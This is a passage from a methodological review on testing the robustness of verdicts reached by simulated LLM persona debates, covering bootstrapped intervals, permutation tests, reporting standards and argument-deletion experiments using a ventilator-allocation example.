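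*IPMAN* uses a version of the hurricane data with 144 specifications to argue that even this many are too hard to read from a curve. It proposes a tree instead. A program splits the specifications in two by whichever choice makes the results within each group most alike, keeps splitting the groups until none can be split further, and then removes the splits that explain little. The pruned tree had ten groups and still explained 91% of the variation. Only one group, defined by four choices together, had consistently negative estimates.

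On the ventilator results, the first split would separate the mixed panel from the other two, which explains 36% of the variance. Requiring the splits to explain 90% would be a mistake here, because much of the remaining variation is noise between runs and the extra branches would fit that noise. *IPMAN* recommends registering the cut-off in advance or stating that the researcher chose it after exploring the data.

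### Intervals from whole debates

Recounts of the same debate are not independent, so the sample size for a confidence interval has to be the number of debates. If the reference setup gives Option 2 in 27 of 30 debates under all three rules, wrongly treating the 90 results as independent gives 90% plus or minus about 6 percentage points. Using the 30 debates gives 90% plus or minus about 11 points.

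For the whole design, the researcher can resample debates by computer, a method known as bootstrapping:

1. In each setup, draw five debates at random from the five that ran, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Every debate brings all its votes and recounts with it.
2. Calculate the survival rate of this new set of 720 debates.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates is the interval.

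Ye and colleagues also treat the run as the unit and resample 10,000 times. They draw seeds instead of single runs, so that two versions of a simulation that share a seed stay together.

With only five debates per setup, the interval comes out about 11% too narrow, so the researcher should widen it to compensate. The interval is also a poor guide to how stable the verdict is within a single setup. If all five debates gave Option 2, every resample of them will too, even though a much less stable verdict could also produce five matching runs.

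This interval applies only to reruns of the same 144 setups, not to other base models. Treating the two base models in the design, with rates of 75.7% and 65.9%, as a random sample of all language models would give an interval of 70.8% plus or minus 62 points, which extends past 100% and is too wide to be useful.

### Separating setup effects from noise

The permutation test from the example of the nurse's votes can also estimate the share of variance that noise alone would produce. The 720 debates form 48 blocks of 15. Debates in a block have the same wording, speaking order, temperature and base model and differ only in the panel. The researcher shuffles the panel labels within each block, keeping each debate's three counts together, and recalculates η². Averaged over thousands of shuffles, the share for seats would be at most about 0.3%, compared with the actual 36%.

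The shares for speaking order and temperature are about 0.1% each, no larger than shuffling the labels would typically produce. They give no evidence that either choice matters on average, though either could matter in combination with another.

Testing every setup separately against the reference can produce false positives. At the usual 5% level, 143 comparisons would produce about seven "significant" differences even if no setup had any effect. A single test of the whole design avoids this, as do corrections for multiple tests. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) addresses the problem for clustered data, such as votes within a debate.

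### Prompt Specification Curve Analysis

The closest published use of these methods on language models is a study of survey answers. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh introduced Prompt Specification Curve Analysis, which varies the prompt. They listed the defensible options for the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the tone of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples in the prompt. These gave 2,592 combinations across six models, of which they ran 600 on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. They checked whether the models reproduced the gap between the parties' supporters.

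On the three questions, the gap was in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications, 34 to 46 points above the chance threshold of about 49% from a permutation test. That margin is reassuring, but prompts sent to the same six models may share errors, just as the hurricane specifications did because they used the same storms.

On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variance and the choice of model 6.5%, while on the other two questions the model mattered most. A variance share from the ventilator case is therefore a poor guide to a debate about assisted dying, for example. The simulated gap between the parties kept its direction under most changes of prompt, but it was 1.71 to 2.17 times the real gap on the questions that the researchers considered well posed.

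### Should anyone test the median?

Simonsohn and colleagues proposed testing a whole curve using a single number, such as the median estimate. In *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, Semken and Rossell (2022) argue that this can go badly wrong in two ways.

The first problem is that all specifications are weighted equally. Semken and Rossell simulated 1,000 people and a treatment with no effect, along with a background factor that influenced the outcome and was correlated with the treatment. Of the two specifications, the one that controlled for the factor correctly showed no effect, and the one that left it out showed an effect that did not exist. The median fell between them, at about 0.5 instead of 0, and the test indicated an effect in all 100 simulations. A larger sample would not have helped, because half of the specifications were wrong.

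The second problem is that a median can hide opposite effects. Orben and Przybylski (2019) used specification curves to conclude that technology use was about as weakly related to teenagers' well-being as eating potatoes. Semken and Rossell reanalysed the data by device and by who assessed the teenager. In an American survey of about 75,000 students, using electronic devices for five hours or more was associated with 1.88 times the odds of suicidal thoughts, while heavy television use was not associated with higher odds. In British data, heavy social media use was associated with 2.72 times the odds of depressive symptoms when teenagers assessed themselves, but with about half the odds of difficulties when their parents assessed them. These associations don't show that the technology caused the differences.

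Their alternative, Bayesian Specification Curve Analysis, gives more weight to specifications that the data support. It scores each specification on how well it fits, with a penalty for every extra variable, and converts the scores into probabilities used as weights. Results for different treatments and outcomes stay separate by default. In the simulation with no real effect, the method produced no false positives.

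A non-exhaustive search found no direct reply from Simonsohn and colleagues, but their original paper contains a partial answer. They include only specifications that the researcher considers valid, and they say that the choice of control variables is often a matter of theory, which the method is not meant to average away. On that view, the specification without the necessary control should never have been in the curve. This answer works if the researcher knows which control is necessary. The supplement to their 2020 article defends the test against a different problem, data that violate the assumptions of the regressions. When such violations made single regressions wrongly find an effect more than 40% of the time, the test of the whole curve did so only about 5% of the time.

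Researchers who leave out bad specifications instead of down-weighting them can disagree about which ones are bad. Auspurg wanted the study with 3.6 billion specifications to use a smaller set of justified ones. In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer that researchers often disagree about what is justified, and that the model Auspurg recommends can itself increase bias.

Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026) have since written, in *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis*, that the Bayesian version does not strictly control false positives in samples of limited size. They propose keeping every control variable in the model and using e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no effect. In that case, an e-value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. E-values can limit the expected share of false findings however strongly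 the tests depend on one another, which would suit recounts of the same ballots. They have low statistical power, so they need large samples or large effects.

The second criticism applies fully to debates, since 70.8% is an average of panels at 95%, 85% and 32.5%. The first applies whenever a weak setup, such as one with a garbled persona, gets the same weight as a good one. The Bayesian remedy does not work for debates, however. Specifications in data analysis are alternative explanations of the same observations, so the observations can be evidence for one of them. Each debate setup generates its own verdicts, which are not evidence of which panel or persona wording was the right one. Researchers have to justify the weights by argument, and they should report the unweighted results for each panel next to any average.

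### What a report has to disclose

The Social Simulation Audit Card, which Ye and colleagues designed for simulations in general, puts these results into a standard form in five steps. The example assumes the researcher registered a survival rate of 80% as the criterion, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Step | Entry for the ventilator design |
|---|---|
| State the claim, its purpose and what must hold | Panels with these moral views choose Option 2, in at least 80% of debates per panel. The result is meant to inform discussion and not to set hospital policy. |
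| Classify each change | Panel and aggregation rule may rightly matter. Wording, speaking order, temperature and base model should not. |
| Choose and register the changes | 144 setups, five runs each, 30 for the reference setup. The menu of four options stays fixed, so the claim is untested for other menus. |
| Report the sensitivity | Rates by panel and rule, variance shares, intervals and the worst setups. |
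| Set the scope of the claim | One of four labels: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. |

By plurality or Borda, the verdict meets the criterion for ADEPT's two panels but fails it for the mixed panel, so the claim is scope-limited. With a threshold of more than two thirds, the verdict holds only for the first panel. If the researcher had registered that every setup must reach 80%, the claim would be labeled implementation-sensitive, because the worst setup in the second panel reached 67% in its fresh runs and differed from the others only in layout, speaking order, temperature and model.

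The card's own test cases show how much depends on the criterion. In the echo-chamber simulation, Ye and colleagues found that persona layout clearly affected how strongly like-minded users clustered, but they had to label the claim that an echo chamber had formed "inconclusive" because they had not defined how much clustering counts as one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds produced a statistically significant 6.2-point change in cooperation, but whether this damaged the claim depended on a tolerance that nobody had set.

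Current practice falls well short of this. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts, in 50 separate tasks. Eight tasks had no reported validation, and 28 of the other 42 had only one kind. Only four papers explained how they turned the model's text into a number or category. In 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Nearly all the tasks were text labelling and none was a moral debate, but a debate program also has to turn free text into a verdict and carries the same risks.

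Desai and colleagues ask researchers to report the exact prompts, the model version and settings, how they extracted answers and how they treated refusals. They also ask for more than one kind of validation. A verdict with no agreed right answer can't be compared with human labels, the most common kind of validation, but experts can still judge whether the speeches represent the assigned views.

For a moral debate, a complete report would therefore contain:

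- the exact definition of the verdict and the criterion for its survival, with the date of registration;
- every persona text, prompt and menu of options, and the program that reads the ballots;
- model versions, temperatures and the dates of the runs;
- the number of runs, failures and wins for each option in every setup;
- the survival rate for each panel and rule, with intervals based on whole debates, and the noise floor of the reference setup;
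- the worst setup in each panel, with its fresh runs;
- the choices that the researcher did not vary.

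## When a stable verdict can be called argument-driven

A complete report of the ventilator design would show how often Option 2 wins, but not why. The personas' arguments may be the reason, but Option 2 could be just as stable because one model with one leaning plays all six personas, because the menu makes it look like the natural compromise, or because facts that count against it drop out of the discussion. All 144 setups use the same scenario and the same four options, and only two base models write the speeches, so varying the other settings can't reveal a problem with the scenario, the options or the models.

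A verdict is argument-driven if it depends more on the content of the arguments exchanged than on the setup or the model's prior leaning. A verdict that stays the same across setups is evidence that no incidental choice in the setup produced it. Ruling out other explanations, such as the model's prior leaning, requires experiments on the arguments themselves.

### What agreement among similar setups confirms

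Biologists and philosophers have argued about this kind of inference since 1966, when the ecologist Richard Levins published *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Because any mathematical model of a population leaves things out, he advised building several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share.

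In a critical assessment of that paper, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) argued that if one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. If every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, the agreement may come from a mistaken assumption that all the models share. Levins replied that the purpose of varying the other assumptions is to show that the result follows from the shared core, and that evidence for the core has to come from observation.

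In a simulated debate, all the setups share the moral views and the arguments, but also the base model, the menu of options and the text of the scenario. A verdict that stays the same under every rewording comes from something the setups share, but the rewordings can't show which of these it is.

William Wimsatt (1981) warned about agreement that only looks independent. One example was a set of models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups. The models all implied that group selection rarely matters, but they shared simplifying assumptions that made it look weak.

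James Woodward (2006), in *Some Varieties of Robustness*, argues that some kinds of robustness deserve more trust than others. When several instruments with unrelated sources of error give the same measurement, the best explanation is usually that the measurement is correct. That reasoning does not apply when several derivations from related assumptions reach the same result. Reworded personas on one base model are much closer to related derivations than to separate instruments.

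Jonah Schupbach (2018) gives the most useful guidance for designing a test. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, he argues that a new check supports a hypothesis if its result would probably have been different under a rival explanation that fits all the earlier results. Suppose the rival explanation is that the base model's leaning produces the verdict. Rewording a persona yet again doesn't test this, because the verdict would stay the same under either explanation. Deleting an argument does, because the verdict would probably change if it depended on that argument but not if it came from the model's leaning.

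### Leanings, lost facts and the effect of discussion itself

Explanations other than argument are realistic. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) simulated three-round debates among six personas of Korean citizens, three on each side of a policy question. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides, and on most questions the even split turned into a clear majority. The researchers then reran the debates as "sealed monologues", in which each persona saw only its own earlier speeches. With five of the six models, the outcomes were nearly the same as in the original debates.

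Starting positions made little difference either. On six of seven questions, rooms ended in similar positions whether they began unanimous for either side or evenly split, sometimes with a majority for a position that nobody had held at the start. A multiverse analysis of such rooms could easily find a stable verdict that the arguments had barely influenced.

Reading the transcripts would not reveal this, because two judge models scored the monologues at least as highly as the real debates on justification, respect and concern for the common good. The other personas did change some positions, about 0.32 per room beyond rerun noise, mostly on the one question the personas had disagreed on beforehand.

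*The Deliberative Illusion* tracked which facts agents lost during debates over 710 ethical cases from Reddit and 1,044 news cases. The researchers broke each case's background into short statements and had GPT-5 mark as critical those whose omission could change the judgment. They gave each agent a subset of the facts and an assigned yes-or-no answer, and the agents talked for three rounds. By the end, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's speech. Losses were highest for GPT-4.1 on the news cases. On the ethical cases, GPT-4.1 lost 54% to 65%, while Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost 22% to 23%.

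Interaction accounts for much of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their views on the news cases without seeing one another's, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in discussion. But the prompts after the opening contained only the agents' latest statements, so agents could not recover a fact once those statements omitted it. ADEPT repeats the full scenario and dialogue at every turn, so it should lose less. The labels are also uncertain, since human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were critical.

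Two further experiments bear on verdicts. In section 5.2, the researchers took ethical cases on which people almost all agree and a single model, given the full story, judged correctly. After a discussion, the group's verdict was wrong in 19.2% of them. The researchers attribute this to lost facts, but the experiment has no comparison group that discussed the cases and kept the facts, and agents who each start with part of the story could go wrong anyway. (The paper also gives 19.2% for the unrelated loss without interaction, so one of the figures may be a slip.)

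Section 5.3 compares the base model's direct yes-or-no answer with the group's majority verdict. The two matched in 66% to 76% of the ethical cases and 59% to 75% of the news cases, although the agents had started with assigned answers. Random guessing would match about half the time. The model's prior leaning therefore predicts the verdict fairly well, but about a quarter or more of the verdicts went the other way, and some matches may have occurred because one side had better arguments.

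Discussion can also push verdicts in a consistent direction when no particular argument is responsible. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, six models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for a greater good. Each model answered alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself, which talked for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment. The copies had names but no moral roles. On dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in groups as alone. Ratings did not change significantly on dilemmas about indirect harm.

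The researchers checked the discussions for talk of harm, emotional language and abstraction, which predict utilitarian shifts in people, and none of them explained the models' shift. The main comparison includes no model that reconsiders alone for six rounds, so reconsidering may account for part of the shift. A ventilator panel's move towards reallocation during the debate could therefore be what this model does in any group. Running the same debate with six copies without personas would show how large that general drift is.

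Mixing base models may not remove a tendency they share. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, a single model responding to its own output settled into a narrow range of meanings, much as groups of models did, and combining model families did not reliably widen the range. Those conversations had no assigned topic, so debates on a fixed question may behave differently.

### Comparing the verdict with the pre-debate vote

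The easiest test is to collect a secret ballot from every persona before the first speech and count the ballots by the same rule as the final vote. If the verdict wins as often before the debate as after it, the debate did not produce it. The personas may still have had good reasons for the verdict, because a model can work out an argument without hearing it from anyone.

Published results differ widely on how much debate changes models' answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compared each model's first and last answers when committees of two or three discussed 50 opinion questions. The chosen option was the same in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Instructions about tone changed what members said far more than what they chose. Members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones.

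Jang's personas changed position much more than Qian's, possibly because of a small difference in the prompts. Qian's prompts included the members' initial answers, while Jang and colleagues kept each persona's recorded vote out of the conversation. When they added one line restating a persona's starting position, far fewer personas changed sides in all six models. A researcher who includes pre-debate votes in later prompts may therefore keep personas from changing sides, and then conclude that the debate had no effect.

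A change from the first ballot to the last does not prove persuasion either, because models often change their answers when asked again. In Jang's study, 16% of answers changed in a second survey with no speeches in between, with rates from 5% to 30% depending on the model. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o reconsidered multiple-choice questions on which they had disagreed. They changed 37% of their answers without any information about the others. Under the same instruction, Qwen3-Plus changed 74% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 12%. The analysis therefore needs both the pre-debate vote and a second ballot from personas who have reconsidered for the same number of rounds without hearing anyone else.

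### Showing the personas only the votes

If a persona switches after learning that four others chose Option 2, it may be following the majority. To measure this, the researcher runs a version in which each persona sees the others' votes but not their reasons. The difference in switching rate between this version and the full debate shows how much of the switching depends on the reasons.

In Hao's study that gap was small. The share of changed answers was 37% with no information, 47% with votes only and 51% with full reasoning. Shu found something similar when seven models judged computer code. One round of debate increased the share of unanimous verdicts, and 91.5% of that increase occurred when the models saw only real votes, 79.6% when they reconsidered alone, and 69% when they saw random votes with template justifications.

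Reasons had more influence in a study that included moral questions. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested three small open-weight models on 2,400 questions, 800 of them about values and moral judgment. They showed a model a disagreeing peer's message with either the reasoning or the final answer removed, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the peer's answer. For Qwen3.5-9B across all questions, the answer alone multiplied the odds of the peer's option by about 1.8 and the reasoning alone by about 3.7. On the values questions, reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of the combined effect in all three models.

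These results don't necessarily conflict, because Batra and colleagues measured shifts in preference after one set of messages, while the other two studies counted changed or unanimous verdicts. The reasoning tends to reveal the answer even with its last line removed, so the 66% to 70% probably includes some simple agreement with a peer.

The same experiments give reason to doubt a persona's own account of why it switched. Batra and colleagues stopped models right after they had read the others' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among models that went on to change their answers in the debate, 49% to 65% already gave their eventual answer at that point, compared with 13% to 35% of those that changed their answers while reconsidering alone. Since the explanation often came after the decision, the new estimates that ADEPT's consequentialist gave as its reason for switching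 may not have caused the switch, though the legal arbiter's speech still could have.

### Removing or weakening the key argument

Zohny suspected that the legal arbiter's claim about English law swayed the second ventilator panel. The most direct way to find out is to delete the claim.

1. Pick the supposedly decisive argument from one batch of transcripts and test it on new runs. An argument chosen and tested on the same runs will look more important than it is.
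2. Run the debate up to the point where the argument appears, replace it with neutral text of the same length, and generate everything after that point again, including the votes.
3. Do the same with a different argument by the same speaker, to see how much any edit disturbs the debate.
4. Log every run in which a later speaker brings the deleted argument back.

Step 4 matters because one model usually writes all the speeches and may well produce the argument again. The main figure should include the runs where this happens, because leaving them out would bias the result towards runs in which the panel was unlikely to use the argument. If the argument returns in most runs, the researcher can tell all personas not to raise it, and give the control runs a similar instruction about the other argument.

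The replacement text needs to be the same length as the argument because length itself can persuade. If an argument does no better than filler of the same length, its content is not what persuades. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a model that included its reasoning persuaded other models 65.8% of the time, against 46.3% without it. Replacing the reasoning with its conclusion, repeated to the same length, raised the rate slightly, to 70.9%. Content mattered too, since inserting another model's reasoning about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%.

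A panel can also have two arguments that are each enough to produce the verdict. Deleting either one then leaves the verdict unchanged, though deleting both might overturn it. This is a reason to delete groups of related arguments as well as single ones before concluding that the arguments do not matter.

Weakening an argument is a subtler test than deleting it. The legal arbiter could say that "some lawyers doubt whether" the courts would allow withdrawal, and if the panel responds to content, its verdict should then move part of the way back. But in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), most models failed to rate strong arguments consistently above weak ones. If the verdict doesn't change, the argument may have been irrelevant, or the model may be unable to tell the two versions apart. Human raters should confirm that the weakened version is weaker.

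The published experiments come close to this test, but none runs it on a moral debate. Qian compared the effect of a peer's argument with that of neutral filler on two open-weight models. After pushback, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier statement fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while the rating from the other model, Inkling, rarely changed. Neither model changed its chosen option much. *ARGORA* (2026) arranges a discussion as a tree of supporting and attacking arguments, deletes one link at a time and recalculates the outcome. This is quick and shows which link the calculation depends on, but the panel doesn't continue the discussion after a deletion, so the method can't show how it would have responded.

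### Giving the argument to another speaker

If the legal claim persuades because of its content, it should work about as well when the nurse makes it. Several experiments suggest that the source of a message strongly affects language models' answers. Batra and colleagues relabelled a disagreeing peer's message as the model's own earlier opinion, without changing a word. The odds that the model would choose the message's answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model, while moving the message within the prompt had almost no effect. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) also reports that agents weigh a response differently depending on whether it is their own or a peer's.

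The effect can reverse when the test measures steadiness of behaviour instead of agreement. In the strategic games of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a Qwen model's choices became 12.9 points steadier when it received a message from its partner, but only 4.4 points steadier when the same text appeared as its own statement. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), all but one of the models accepted a counterargument more often when a user made it in conversation than when they read it as neutral judges.

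A verdict can reasonably depend in part on who is speaking. A claim about English law is better evidence when it comes from a lawyer than from a nurse. Batra and colleagues found that describing a speaker's track record as strong or poor influenced all three models more than describing the speaker as a professor or a member of the public, and a track record is the better reason for trust. The speaker should matter little for arguments that don't rely on expertise, such as a claim that everyone should have an equal chance.

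The new speaker should make the argument at the same point in the debate as the old one. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent with false information seemed to sway the group, but most of its influence came from always speaking last.

### Two invented verdicts

The table gives invented results for two verdicts, each as the share of results that give the verdict, with 300 debates in each condition.

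| Condition | Verdict A | Verdict B |
|---|---|---|
| Full debate | 90% | 78% |
| Pre-debate vote | 88% | 30% |
| Second vote after reconsidering alone | 89% | 33% |
| Personas see only the votes | 89% | 41% |
| Key argument replaced with neutral text | 87% | 34% |
| Another argument replaced | 90% | 75% |
| Key argument made by another persona | 90% | 72% |
| Largest gap between two options of an implementation choice | 4 points | 12 points |

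Verdict A is more stable than verdict B, but B is more plausibly argument-driven. A already won 88% of the time before the debate began, and removing its key argument lowers its win rate by 3 points, give or take about 5, which is not a detectable effect. A's stability may come from the personas' principles or from the base model's leaning. Asking the same model for its verdict without any persona would help to separate these two explanations.

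B won only 30% of the pre-debate votes, and 33% after the personas had reconsidered alone. Its share rose to 41% when they saw the votes, and to 78% only when they also saw the reasons. Removing the key argument lowered B's share by 44 points, give or take about 7, almost back to its starting level, while removing another argument lowered it by only 3. The key argument was nearly as effective when a different persona made it.

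### Four possible standards

Researchers could use any of four standards to decide whether a stable verdict is argument-driven, and the standards give different results for A and B.

| Standard | Verdict A | Verdict B |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict survives in a fixed share of results, say 80% | Meets it | Narrowly fails |
| Changing the setup moves the verdict no more than rerunning it does | Meets it | Fails |
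| Implementation choices move it by less than a registered tolerance, say 10 points | Meets it | Narrowly fails |
| Removing the key argument moves it more than any implementation choice does | Fails | Meets it |

A fixed share is easy to preregister and to understand, but it measures stability regardless of the cause. Comparing the share with a chance level near 49%, as Crainic and colleagues do, is better than using a round number, but a model's leaning can push the share above chance as easily as an argument can.

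Comparing the variation with the noise floor is a weaker test than it sounds. If a verdict changes in 40% of reruns, a fairly large effect of wording can go undetected, so an erratic debate passes more easily than a steady one. With few runs, almost any debate passes because small samples can't detect differences. The test also penalises a panel for responding to a substantive choice. The noise floor works better as a baseline for measuring other effects.

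Requiring invariance only over implementation choices avoids that last problem. This resembles the view of Libert and colleagues that a coherent policy stays the same when the morally relevant features of a situation stay the same, and can change when they change. None of their nine models managed this across all three test scenarios. But a panel that ignores every argument is perfectly invariant, so invariance alone cannot show that arguments drive a verdict.

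Only comparing the effects of arguments and setup tests where the verdict comes from. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) applies a similar idea to logic puzzles, where an effective debate should correct errors by exchanging reasoning instead of pooling independent guesses. However, the size of each effect depends on how much the researcher varies the arguments or setup. Someone whose only setup change is varying the temperature between 0.7 and 0.8 will find that arguments matter more than setup in almost any debate. Researchers therefore have to register their list of implementation choices before the runs and include the ones known to matter, such as persona layout.

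The most defensible rule combines the last two standards. The argument's effect should clearly exceed the largest implementation effect, and the report should state the two together. For B, the difference is 32 points, give or take about 10, so B is argument-driven but also somewhat sensitive to implementation. If changing a persona's layout had moved B by 40 points, B would not count as argument-driven, even if the argument also had a large effect.

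The comparison should keep the panel and the base model fixed. Removing the legal arbiter removes both a vote and an argument, so it can't separate the effect of the seat from the effect of the argument. If deleting the argument overturns B with one base model but not with another, B is argument-driven only for the first.

### Should a balanced question give unstable verdicts?

One objection to rewarding stability is that when the considerations on each side are about equal, a fair panel should sometimes go one way and sometimes the other, so a verdict that never changes would suggest bias. This objection has some support, since verdicts on ambiguous cases change more between runs and models disagree with one another more on hard cases. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, different models gave the same verdict 24.6% of the time on the dilemmas that made a reasoning model recheck its thinking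 most, and 81.7% on others.

A balanced question does not call for a random answer. If two hospitals put the same case to the same panel and only one is told to withdraw a ventilator, nothing justifies the difference in what happens to their patients. A panel can express balance consistently by splitting 3–3 in most runs or, if that is an option, by regularly answering "no clear answer". Libert and colleagues similarly count a model as indecisive if it acts in about half of identical runs, but as decisive if it always waits for a human decision.

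The objection is right about one kind of instability, which arises when an argument comes up in some runs but not others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Option 3 wins 85% of the runs in which someone raises the loss of public trust and 20% of the others, and that the point comes up in half the runs. Option 3 then wins only 52.5% overall, yet the verdict may depend almost entirely on whether someone raises public trust. Personas already inclined towards Option 3 may be the ones who raise it, so the researcher would test this by inserting the argument in a random half of new runs. If the gap persists, the report should treat the presence of the argument as a condition of the verdict, as it would the makeup of the panel.

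Balanced questions may even be the best place to look for argument-driven verdicts. In Jang's rooms, other speakers' influence was concentrated in the one question that divided the personas beforehand. Arguments can affect the verdict less when the base model leans strongly.

### Why a stable verdict need not be correct

An argument can persuade a panel reliably and still be bad. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge who never responds to a good argument is a poor judge, and so is one who sides with whichever advocate is more skilled. The deletion test can't distinguish a panel that weighs arguments well from one that gives in to them, because both would change their verdicts if the argument were deleted.

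Agreement is not a reliable sign of correctness either. On questions with known answers, Batra and colleagues found that all three agents gave the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often when they debated than when they reconsidered alone. On questions the agents had initially disagreed about, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents working alone.

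People can often check the premises of a moral verdict even when nobody can check the verdict itself. If B rests on the legal arbiter's claim and the hospital's lawyers find it wrong, the researcher can put the correct law into the scenario and rerun the debate. If B then fell back to near its pre-debate 30%, that would mean the panel had reliably reached its verdict from a false premise.
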